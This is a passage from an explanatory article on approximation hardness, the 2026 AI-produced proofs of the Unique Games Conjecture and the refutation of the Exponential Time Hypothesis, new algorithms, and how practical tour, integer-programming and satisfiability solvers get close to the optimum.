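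Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that the conjecture implies a limit of 0.878 for Max-Cut. In outline, their reduction replaces each node with a set of $2^k$ points, one for every string of $k$ bits, with each position in the string representing a colour. It uses the game's rules to match positions between strings, then links strings that differ in about 84.5% of the matched positions.

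If a good colouring exists, dividing each cloud according to the bit at the position of its node's colour cuts about 84.5% of the links. If none exists, no cut can gain much by relying on a few positions, and the best choice is essentially to divide each cloud by a majority vote of all the bits, which cuts about 74.2%. The ratio 0.742/0.845 is about 0.878. The same two percentages arise for arrows at 134 degrees, the worst angle for the Goemans–Williamson algorithm.

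In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every constraint satisfaction problem. In these problems, each variable takes a value from a fixed finite set, each constraint involves at most a fixed number of variables, and the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. If the conjecture holds, a standard semidefinite relaxation with suitable rounding gives the best possible guarantee for all of them. The theorem does not cover tours or bin packing, which have a different form.

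Some theorists doubted the conjecture. The best evidence for it came in 2018 from a series of papers that took theorists halfway to a proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). The papers showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games in which some colouring satisfies half of the rules from games in which no colouring satisfies more than a tiny fraction. The same work raised the hardness bound for vertex cover to $\sqrt2$, about 1.414.

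### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, one of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The proof gives a polynomial-time translation from 3SAT to unique games for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2. It also has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

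In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) identifies the main new device as a "latent alphabet gadget", which encodes labels in a much larger hidden set of symbols and adds noise. The noise rarely changes the label that an honest player's symbols decode to, but it affects a broad class of linear tests enough for an existing theorem to complete the argument.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published text messages in which Moshkovitz called the new code "some alien craziness" and complained that nobody could read the paper without AI help. Moshkovitz also suspected that a more natural proof might exist, based on a code made from half-spaces.

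OpenAI's model also produced direct proofs for the conjecture's main applications. These proofs start from established results on PCPs and label cover, so the bounds of 0.878 for Max-Cut and 2 for vertex cover do not depend on the Unique Games proof. Moshkovitz noted that the direct proofs also cover all constraint satisfaction problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* adds a bound for Min-UnCut, in which the school counts the quarrelling pairs it leaves together instead of those it separates. The best division is the same as for Max-Cut, but it is NP-hard to guarantee a count within any fixed factor of the minimum.

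Three weeks before the release, Dor Minzer of MIT and two graduate students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had published a related result. They had found their proof by April 2026 and were still writing it up. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on 11 September friends alerted Minzer to rumours that OpenAI had solved the conjecture. The team posted a 95-page draft three days later, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

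*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) concerns games in which a colour at one end of a link determines the colour at the other end, but a colour at that other end leaves four choices at the first. Deductions then branch, so the quick method for unique games no longer works. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to tell 4-to-1 games in which some colouring satisfies every rule from games in which no colouring satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the rules. OpenAI's release contained a stronger theorem, which needs only two choices instead of four.

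Suppose we know that three colours are enough to colour a network so that linked nodes always differ. The 4-to-1 theorem implies that finding a valid colouring is still NP-hard even with 100 colours, or any other fixed number. Theorists had previously proved this only for up to five colours. The best efficient algorithms use a number of colours that grows slightly more slowly than the fifth root of the number of nodes.

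### Where the bounds are still far apart

For metric tours, the gap between the best algorithm and the best hardness theorem is still very large. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, searched for better gadgets with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code. Using a gadget with 12 points and 20 links, they proved that it is NP-hard to find a metric tour guaranteed to be within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest. The previous constant was 117/116, and the first explicit one, from 1999, was 5381/5380.

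The table gives both bounds as percentages above the shortest tour. The last row is the earlier example of legs that take between 10 and 12 minutes.

| Distances | Efficient algorithms guarantee at most | NP-hard to guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Any metric | 50% | 0.91% |
| Only 1 or 2 | 14.3% | 0.19% |
| Between 10 and 12 | 10% | 0.04% |

The second and third hardness bounds come from Liu and colleagues, and their proof shows why such constants are tiny. They translate Håstad's equations into tours through points at distances of 1 or 2. A tour of $N$ points has length $N$ plus the number of legs of length 2, and each violated equation adds one such leg. In the bad case, about half of the equations fail. But each equation takes up about 263 points, so the failures lengthen the tour by only about $0.5/263$, or 0.19%.

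Most of this bulk is needed to keep variables consistent. A variable appears in many equations, and each appearance needs its own copy in the tour. Without further constraints, a tour could represent the same variable as 0 in one place and 1 in another, which would destroy the gap. The construction therefore adds roughly 30 equations for every original one, each stating that two copies are equal. These lengthen the tour without widening the gap, so a more compact gadget would give a larger constant.

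The true limit for metric tours could thus lie anywhere from 0.91% to just under 50%. A small hardness constant may not mean that good guarantees are possible, since such constants have risen for other problems. The bound for vertex cover rose from 7/6 to about 1.36, then to $\sqrt2$ and finally to 2, each time through a new proof technique.

Nagda and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on versions of Max-Cut that divide a network into more than two parts. For four parts, they proved that guaranteeing more than 0.987 of the optimum is NP-hard, down from 0.9883. For three parts, they lowered the best threshold from a gadget from 0.9853 to 0.9649, but a proof with a purpose-built PCP had already given a stronger result of 16/17, or 0.941. The four-part gadget has 19 variables, and checking one candidate was so slow that the team had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program by a factor of 10,000.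 Because both problems are constraint satisfaction problems, theorists have known since October 2026 that their exact limits are those of the semidefinite relaxation, and gadgets can no longer improve on them.

### What the theorems leave open

The Max-Cut theorem implies that if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm returns a cut less than 0.88 times the size of the best one on some networks. Each algorithm must fail this way on infinitely many networks, because otherwise a programmer could store the best cuts for the exceptions. Different algorithms may fail on different networks.

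If P = NP, efficient algorithms could solve all these problems exactly. Even if P ≠ NP, the theorems apply only to polynomial-time algorithms, so exponential-time algorithms may still find the best solutions to small instances.

The theorems also reveal little about how large an instance must be before it is hard. The proofs that reach exact thresholds produce enormous instances. Håstad's coded tables contain the value of every possible yes-or-no function of a witness's answer, so an answer of $u$ bits needs a table of $2^{2^u}$ bits. A three-bit answer needs 256 bits, a five-bit answer needs about 4 billion, and a six-bit answer needs about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Theorists can treat the table size as a constant because $u$ does not grow with the original problem, but no computer could store most of the resulting instances.

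For any single instance, a very short program can print the best solution. The difficulty is finding that program, and NP-hardness does not measure how hard that is for a particular network. Broad families of instances can also be easy. Bafna and Minzer describe results showing that nearly satisfiable unique games are easy on expanders, which are networks where every group of up to half of the nodes has many links to the rest.

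The guarantee also depends on the value of the optimum. The Goemans–Williamson algorithm drops to 0.878 of the best cut only on networks where the best cut contains around 84.5% of the links. If the best cut contains 99% of the links, the algorithm guarantees a cut that contains, on average, about 93.6% of the links, which is 0.946 of the best.

Limits for typical instances need separate arguments and usually further conjectures. For large random networks in which every node has four links, Nagda and colleagues gave an efficient way to prove that no cut contains more than 91.6% of the links. If a conjecture by Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu is true, no efficient method can prove a bound below 91.1%. Both results are about proving that no better cut exists, so a planner might find the best cut of such a network and still have no efficient way to prove that it is the best.

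Inapproximability theorems apply equally to people and machines if both compute in polynomial time, but they don't imply that both will find equally good solutions. On a satisfiable formula of 1,000 clauses, one planner might assign values by tossing coins and satisfy about 875 clauses, while another finds an assignment that satisfies all 1,000. This is consistent with Håstad's theorem, even though no efficient algorithm has a better guarantee than coin tossing.

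## Could a more capable agent find better algorithms and so escape the limits?

Some computational limits are permanent, while others last only until somebody finds a better algorithm. In 2026, AI models overturned several limits that most experts had believed in. Whether a more capable agent could escape a given limit depends on the reasons for believing that the limit holds.

| Basis of the limit | Example | What would remove it |
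|---|---|---|
| Proved outright | Sorting 25 parcels by comparing pairs takes at least 84 comparisons in the worst case | Nothing, unless other operations are allowed |
| Depends on P ≠ NP | No efficient algorithm guarantees a ratio below 2 for museum cameras | A proof that P = NP |
| Depends on a stronger hypothesis | Solving 3SAT takes exponential time | A refutation of the hypothesis, which came in October 2026 |
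| Best method known | Finding the shortest tour of $n$ addresses takes about $2^n$ steps | Any better method |

### Limits with a proof

The sorting limit follows from counting. Each comparison has two possible results, so 83 comparisons can produce at most $2^{83}$, or $9.7 \times 10^{24}$, different sequences of results. Twenty-five parcels have $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ possible orders, so some orders would produce the same results and the clerk could not tell them apart. A more intelligent clerk would face the same limit. But a clerk who can read the weights off the labels can avoid it by putting each parcel straight into a numbered slot, without comparing any two.

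Most unconditional proofs also leave room for better algorithms, because they apply only to certain operations. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a sum computed from a square grid of numbers. If the grid has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job. The proof shows that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

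Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this doesn't settle P versus NP. Computers can do more than add and multiply, and the extra operations might make the problem easier. The proven minimum number of steps, $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$, is also small at ordinary sizes. If $c$ were 1, it would be only about 3 million for a 1,000-by-1,000 grid.

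A few limits apply to every possible program. For some versions of Super Mario Brothers and similar games, no algorithm can always determine whether a player can reach a given level, according to Gasarch's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026). An agent could still find the answer for many positions.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables. If this is true, better algorithms could lower the exponent from $n$ to a fraction of $n$, but not below $cn$.

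OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic released its own. Both companies' algorithms take time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The new exponent is $n$ divided by a factor that grows without limit, so it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. But the factor grows extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the $O$ were 1, the factor would be about 1.4 for a million variables and 2.8 for $10^{100}$ variables.

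*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods, which counts the assignments that satisfy a formula and so also determines whether any exist. If 100 variables split into two groups of 50 and no clause mentions variables from both, the algorithm can count the satisfying assignments for each group separately and multiply the two counts. It then examines about $2 \times 2^{50}$ assignments instead of $2^{100}$. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm alters the clauses by an adjustable amount $T$ until the formula nearly splits, and then recovers the original count.

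Five of the eight assignments to $x$, $y$ and $z$ satisfy both "$x$ or $y$" and "$y$ or $z$". The clauses share $y$, so the formula doesn't split into independent parts.

1. Write each clause as an expression that equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all eight assignments gives 5.
2. In the second clause, replace $y$ with $(1-T)y + Tz$. The total becomes $5 - 2T$.
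3. At $T = 1$ the second clause mentions only $z$, so the formula splits. Three assignments of $x$ and $y$ satisfy the first clause and one value of $z$ satisfies the second, for a total of $3 \times 1 = 3$.
4. The total follows a straight line with slope −2, so going back from $T = 1$ to $T = 0$ raises it from 3 to 5, the original count.

In a large formula the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs its value and rates of change at several settings of $T$. It cannot remove every link between groups at any one setting, and the rates of change take a lot of computation. Together, these problems offset most of the saving.

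Within a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had found an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas were their own.

### What fell with the hypothesis

Theorists had derived hundreds of other lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and all of them lost their support. A stronger version of the hypothesis, under which satisfiability with long enough clauses takes almost $2^n$ steps, was also false. Some problems gained faster algorithms immediately. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover as one of these problems, which gained a faster algorithm because a formula can describe a vertex cover with few extra variables.

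Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The best algorithms for these still take roughly $2^n$ and $2^{n/2}$ steps, respectively. Translating either problem into 3SAT creates too many variables. For example, a formula for a tour of 60 addresses might record each address's position in the tour. That takes six bits per address, or 360 variables, before encoding any distances. An algorithm with an exponent slightly below 360 would still be far slower than the method of Bellman, Held and Karp, which has an exponent of about 60.

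Fortnow also notes that a false hypothesis can have true consequences. For instance, the hypothesis implied that finding a group of $k$ mutual acquaintances among $n$ people takes time that grows roughly like $n^k$. That may still be true, but theorists now need another reason to believe it.

Cluster editing shows how such a question can reopen. The task is to add or remove at most $k$ links so that a network falls into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. The hypothesis had ruled out algorithms whose running time is subexponential in $k$. Refuting it did not immediately provide such an algorithm, because the standard translation into 3SAT produced formulas that were too large. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) uses a more compact translation to obtain one.

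Many of the old bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend returning to a 1990 hypothesis that rules out times such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$ for 3SAT but allows the new algorithms. For tours in the plane, the 1999 hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, and the 1990 hypothesis still rules out $n^{0.49}$. If the 1990 hypothesis is true, these problems are nearly as hard as theorists believed before October.

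### Why nobody can use the new algorithm

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, this version therefore tries every assignment.

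An asymptotic bound describes growth as inputs become arbitrarily large and leaves out constant factors. Here the constant is in the exponent and the improvement grows very slowly, so even with a small constant, the benefit appears only on enormous inputs. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a formula needs before OpenAI's general bound beats exhaustive search. The number is more than $10^{32}$ if the constant is 2, about $10^{126}$ if it is 3, and about $10^{3517}$ if it is 10.

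Better engineering has improved Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm, but not nearly enough to make it usable. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) used Claude models to tune the method for formulas with as many clauses as variables. This lowered the size at which it overtakes the best older algorithms from $2^{33858}$ clauses to about $2^{420}$. For general formulas, Majdoddin found that no algorithm built on the same grid structure can overtake the older ones below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so a usable algorithm would need a new idea.

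Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind most practical satisfiability solvers. A clause-learning solver assigns variables until it reaches a contradiction, then adds a clause that rules out the combination of assignments that caused it. The method has no comparable guarantee, but it often solves formulas far too large for exhaustive search.

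### Other discoveries of 2026

Two more hypotheses were disproved in October. One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places on a network. Anthropic's algorithms for both rely on a new way to multiply long, thin matrices. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) explains that this technique adapts an older method to compute only the entries needed.

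The table compares these and two other new algorithms with the best previous ones. The last column ignores constant factors, which could easily cancel the smaller savings.

| Problem | Previous time | New time | Example size | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | $n^2$ | $n^{1.9992}$ | A billion numbers | 1.6% |
| All shortest routes | $n^3$ | $n^{2.9995}$ | A million places | 0.7% |
| Multiplying whole numbers | $n \log n$ | $n(\log n)^{0.99995}$ | A trillion bits each | 0.02% |
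| Multiplying matrices | $n^{2.3712}$ | $n^{2.25}$ | 10,000 rows and columns | 67% |

A list would need about $10^{376}$ numbers before the new 3SUM exponent halved the work.

Matrix multiplication improved much more. According to Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), the exponent in its running time fell from 3 to 2.807 in 1969 and to 2.376 by 1990, and then by only 0.005 over the next 36 years. OpenAI's model lowered it by a further 0.12 in one step, for matrices of complex numbers. The exponent cannot fall below 2, because any method has to read all $n^2$ entries of each matrix.

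The algorithms behind the records since 1990 have such large constants that nobody uses them. Aaronson notes that the new algorithm takes a completely different approach, so its constants may differ too.

Gasarch also asks whether a tidy formula is a sign that a method is optimal. The formula $n \log n$ looked like a natural limit for multiplying whole numbers, but this was wrong. OpenAI's first improvement was even smaller than the one in the table, and open-source contributors increased it within weeks.

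In November OpenAI released an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of choosing quantities to maximize a total under linear constraints, as in the subtour relaxation for tours. Polynomial-time methods already existed, but their number of steps depended on how many digits the input numbers had. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the number of variables and constraints alone. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization. Practical solvers were already fast on most linear programs, so users may notice little difference.

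An attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK refuted no general hypothesis, but it mattered in practice. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Its security relied on the assumption that nobody could find a good attack. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model, working with one researcher, had found an attack in 60 hours that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts an attacker's work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$, a factor of about $10^{19}$. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

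### How often the search succeeds

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and its October release covered 372 of them, or 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed. The model had solved special cases of another 27%. The release included complete computer-checkable proofs for 42% of the 372. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They estimate, very roughly, that the computing cost of an average result was 100 to 1,000 dollars.

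A 9% success rate is very high for problems that specialists had failed to solve, but that attempt left more than 90% of them unsolved, though some may have been solved since. The October release included a proof that writing the permanent of an $n \times n$ grid as a determinant, a similar but easily computed sum, takes a grid with at least about $n^3$ rows. Seven weeks later, Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP showed that no fixed power of $n$ is enough.

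Progress in algorithms was uneven before AI as well. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through decades of textbooks and papers. Nearly half had hardly improved, while 14% had improved by orders of magnitude more than hardware. Some families stop improving because a proved bound rules out further improvement, as with sorting by comparisons. Others may have stopped only because no one has found a better idea yet, and a family's history alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

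### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof by people or machines, because it would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network. A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, and that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres must once have looked just as hopeless, since its proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Scott Aaronson had written on 25 November that a proof of P ≠ NP no longer seemed far off.

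The failure of the other hypotheses is only weak evidence against P ≠ NP. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why P ≠ NP has better support. A fast algorithm for 3SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which seems too good to be true. A faster algorithm for 3SUM speeds up only the 15 to 20 problems known to be equivalent to it, so the hypothesis that no such algorithm existed relied mainly on many people having tried and failed to find one.

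A more capable agent could also make the limits firmer by proving the conjectures they depend on. The Unique Games proof did this for many approximation bounds, which now depend only on P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would make them unconditional.

Settling whether P equals NP would not determine what an agent can do in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or that P and NP could differ while solvers and neural networks handle the instances people care about. In November, Fortnow asked what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods cannot already do.

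## How near the optimum do solvers get on real and random instances?

The best guarantee for metric tours allows a tour almost 50% longer than the shortest, but practical programs usually find one within 1 or 2% of the shortest, even with a million stops. Solvers also do well on many scheduling and design problems. On some kinds of random network, though, every known fast method gives solutions far from the optimum.

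### Improving a tour

Most practical methods start with a rough tour and make small changes that shorten it, an approach called local search. The simplest version, 2-opt, dates from the 1950s. It removes two legs, splitting the tour into two stretches, and reconnects them in the only other way possible. If the result is shorter, 2-opt keeps it and looks for another exchange. Suppose four addresses lie at the corners of a 1 km square, and the van drives both diagonals and two opposite sides, a total of 4.83 km. Replacing the diagonals with the other two sides reduces this to 4 km.

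A 2-opt search ends when no exchange of two legs helps, although a much shorter tour may exist. The 3-opt method exchanges up to three legs at a time and so finds improvements that 2-opt misses. Exchanging four or five would find still more, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly. In 1973 Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published a method that makes long exchanges out of short ones:

1. Remove one leg, so that the tour becomes a path with a fixed end and a free end.
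2. Link the free end to a nearby stop on the path. This creates a loop with a tail. Remove the leg of the loop that leads away from that stop, which gives a new path with a different free end.
3. Record the length of the tour that would result from joining the two ends. Then repeat the second step, even if the last exchange made the tour longer, as long as the path and its next link are together shorter than the best tour so far.
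4. When no exchange qualifies, keep the best tour recorded along the way.

A link added in one step cannot be removed later in the same chain, so every chain ends. When Lin–Kernighan can find no more improvements, Iterated Lin–Kernighan changes four links at random, runs Lin–Kernighan again from there, and keeps the new tour if it is shorter.

### How quickly the returns shrink

Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, compared these methods on random points in a square. Nobody knew the shortest tours for the larger maps, so they compared tour lengths with the Held–Karp bound, the optimum of the subtour relaxation. On such maps the shortest tour is about 0.7% longer than this bound. The table gives average results for 10,000 stops on a 150 MHz processor, and its third column adjusts for the 0.7% gap.

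| Method | Above the bound | Above the optimum | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unvisited address | 24.3% | 23.4% | 0.3 |
| Christofides | 9.9% | 9.1% | 42 |
| 2-opt | 5.0% | 4.3% | Under 5 |
| 3-opt | 3.0% | 2.3% | 4.7 |
| Lin–Kernighan | 2.0% | 1.3% | 10 |
| Iterated Lin–Kernighan, 1,000 rounds | 1.2% | 0.5% | 292 |

Switching from the nearest-address rule to 2-opt takes a few seconds and cuts the gap above the bound by 19 percentage points. Iterated Lin–Kernighan takes about 30 times as long as plain Lin–Kernighan and cuts the gap by less than one point more. The gaps hardly depend on the number of stops. Lin–Kernighan's routes were 2.0% above the bound for both a thousand stops and a million, and the million-stop run took 44 minutes. Johnson and McGeoch doubted that differences as small as 0.1% matter in practice, though that depends on how much money the route involves.

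A better starting tour does not always lead to a better final one. With 1,000 stops, one construction method produced tours 11.4% above the bound, and 2-opt only improved them to 8.5%. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the shortest usable link, started at 17.6%, but 2-opt brought its tours down to 4.9%. Even random tours, more than 20 times as long as the bound, ended at 7.9%. Johnson and McGeoch suggest that local search needs a starting tour with defects it can repair.

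### Proving that a tour is optimal

Local search cannot prove that its tour is the shortest. To prove this, solvers use branch-and-cut, which starts with the subtour relaxation and raises its lower bound by adding cutting planes and by branching.

*Cutting* means finding a rule that every real tour satisfies but the current fractional solution violates. The solver adds the rule and solves the relaxation again. When new rules stop helping much, the solver turns to *branching*. It picks a link, divides the tours into those that use it and those that don't, and computes a lower bound on the tour length in each group. If a group's bound is at least the length of the best tour found so far, the solver discards the group because it can't contain a shorter tour. Once the solver has discarded every group, the best tour found is optimal.

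In March 2025 William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues finished such a proof for a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The round trip takes 178 days, and the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes the problem as the largest road-map instance ever solved. Proving the tour optimal took far more work than finding it. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun used LKH, a descendant of Lin–Kernighan, to find a tour within 0.09% of the optimum an hour after receiving the data, and an optimal one the next day. The whole computation lasted about three months and used roughly 44 years of processor time.

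That was still a great improvement on 2016, when a proof for 49,603 historic sites in the United States took 231 processor-years. The Korean search had only 2,121 subproblems, compared with 830,505 in the earlier one, because the team spent more effort choosing each split. The team could not rule out that its new strategy had been lucky on the Korean instance.

The record for exact solutions rose from 318 stops in 1980 to 7,397 in 1994. The largest instance solved so far has 85,900 stops and comes from chip design. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the computation to 2005 and 2006.

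For larger instances, solvers can still prove a small gap. The World tour visits 1,904,711 towns and research bases. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata found a tour of 7,515,756 km, the shortest known according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. A lower bound from 2007 proves that this tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible one, so no planner, however intelligent, can shorten it by more than about 3,500 km. Nagata's tour is 44 metres shorter than the previous record, and improvements since May 2010 total about 41 km, or 0.0005%.

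The proven gap is also small, at 0.38%, for a tour of 1.33 billion stars, according to a reader's comment in the geeknews forum thread *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*.

### Integer programming

Solving an integer program means finding the highest or lowest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, where some or all variables must be whole numbers. Planners can describe many scheduling, routing and investment problems this way. General-purpose solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi use the same combination of relaxations, cuts and branching as the tour solvers.

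The earlier knapsack example shows how a solver proves a gap by branching. The bag holds 10 kg, and the items are A (7 kg, worth 8,000), B (3 kg, worth 3,110), C (5 kg, worth 5,590) and D (5 kg, worth 5,580). Suppose the solver has already found that A and B fit together, for a total worth of 11,110.

1. The relaxation allows fractions of items. Its best load is A and three fifths of C, worth 11,354. The known load is therefore at most 2.1% below the optimum.
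2. The solver branches on C. If C goes in, A no longer fits, and the best load is C and D, worth 11,170. If C stays out, the relaxation packs A and three fifths of D, worth 11,348. The best load is now 11,170, at most 1.6% below the optimum.
3. The solver branches on D in the group without C. If D goes in, the best load is D and B, worth 8,690. If D stays out, it is A and B, worth 11,110. Both are below 11,170, so C and D is optimal.

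The load was already optimal after the second step, and the user could have stopped there with a proof that it was within 1.6% of the optimum. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) describes this ability to return a bound along with a solution as a major advantage over heuristics.

### Clause learning

Allowing values between true and false gives no useful bound for satisfiability, so its solvers rely on logical deduction. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not $a$ or $b$", "not $a$ or not $p$ or $c$" and "not $b$ or not $c$". The solver sets $p$ to true, then assigns values to 30 unrelated variables, then sets $a$ to true. The first two clauses now force $b$ and $c$ to be true, which violates the third.

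A simple solver undoes its latest choices one by one, and could hit the same contradiction again under each of the roughly one billion settings of the other 30 variables. A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction back to $p$ and $a$ and adds the clause "not $p$ or not $a$". It then returns directly to the point where it set $p$, and never tries making both $p$ and $a$ true again.

This works well when most contradictions involve only a few variables. Formulas that describe computer chips are often like this, because each component connects to only a few others. These formulas can have millions of variables and still be easy to solve.

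### How much faster solvers have become

Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. Computers had become about 20 times faster, and better algorithms made solvers about another 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on integer programs, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000. These averages understate the progress, since the old solvers could not solve many instances that modern ones finish in seconds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup for integer programs since the early 2000s at between a thousand and a million times, including hardware.

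Estimates over other periods are higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* gives a 780,000-fold speedup for integer programming between 1991 and 2015 from better software alone. That period includes the 1990s, when solver developers introduced many cutting methods. Such estimates also depend heavily on the test instances.

For satisfiability, the improvement was divided more evenly between algorithms and hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of instances, so twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

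### Recent kinds of solver

Graphics processors have begun to speed up linear programming. The usual method, simplex, moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions. Each move depends on the last, so simplex gains little from thousands of processors working in parallel. Newer methods consist mostly of multiplying matrices by vectors, which graphics processors do quickly.

Neural networks that construct tours directly have been less successful. In the 1990s Johnson and McGeoch found none that matched 3-opt. In February 2026, the best learned method on Wizwand's leaderboard for 5,000 stops, *Traveling Salesperson Problem on TSP5000* (2026), was 5.49% above the optimum, while LKH matched the optimum. The learned method took 2.5 hours for the test set and LKH took 9.6. But the learned method's gap is slightly worse than 2-opt achieved on random maps of similar size in the 1990s.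 The leaderboard may omit stronger methods, and a capable AI system can run LKH instead of constructing tours with a neural network.

Language models can also improve the formulation a solver receives. The same problem can be written as an integer program in many correct ways, and solvers may solve one far faster than another. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to evolve formulations in search of ones that solvers can solve efficiently.

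### Why practice beats the worst case

Local search performs far better on random maps than in the worst case. On metric instances, a badly chosen starting tour can leave 2-opt with a tour at least $\sqrt{n}/4$ times as long as the shortest, which is 250 times for a million stops. 2-opt can also take about $2^{n/2}$ exchanges to finish. On random maps with a million stops, Johnson and McGeoch's version finished after about 147,000 exchanges, with a gap of around 4%.

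Solvers get close to the optimum on real instances partly because these instances have structure. On a map, good tours mostly link each stop to others nearby, so Johnson and McGeoch's programs tried only links between each stop and its 20 nearest neighbours, and still found good tours. The instances on which 2-opt does badly are artificial and depend on exact distances.

Linear programming shows the same contrast between worst-case and practical performance. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method visits an exponential number of corners. The ellipsoid method later solved every linear program in polynomial time. However, *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) notes that no implementation of it ever performed satisfactorily, while versions of the simplex method produced astonishing results.

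Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this in 2001 with smoothed analysis, which measures the average running time when a little random noise is added to the numbers in the worst possible instance. They proved that a version of the simplex method then takes polynomial time on average, with a bound that grows only polynomially as the noise shrinks. Measured distances, prices and times always contain some error, so a real instance is unlikely to match one of the rare bad cases exactly.

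Matthias Englert, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2007 that noise has the same effect on 2-opt. The search can run for a very long time only by making a long series of tiny improvements. Once the stops have moved slightly at random, it is unlikely that any available exchange shortens the tour by only a tiny amount, so the search soon reaches a tour it can't shorten further.

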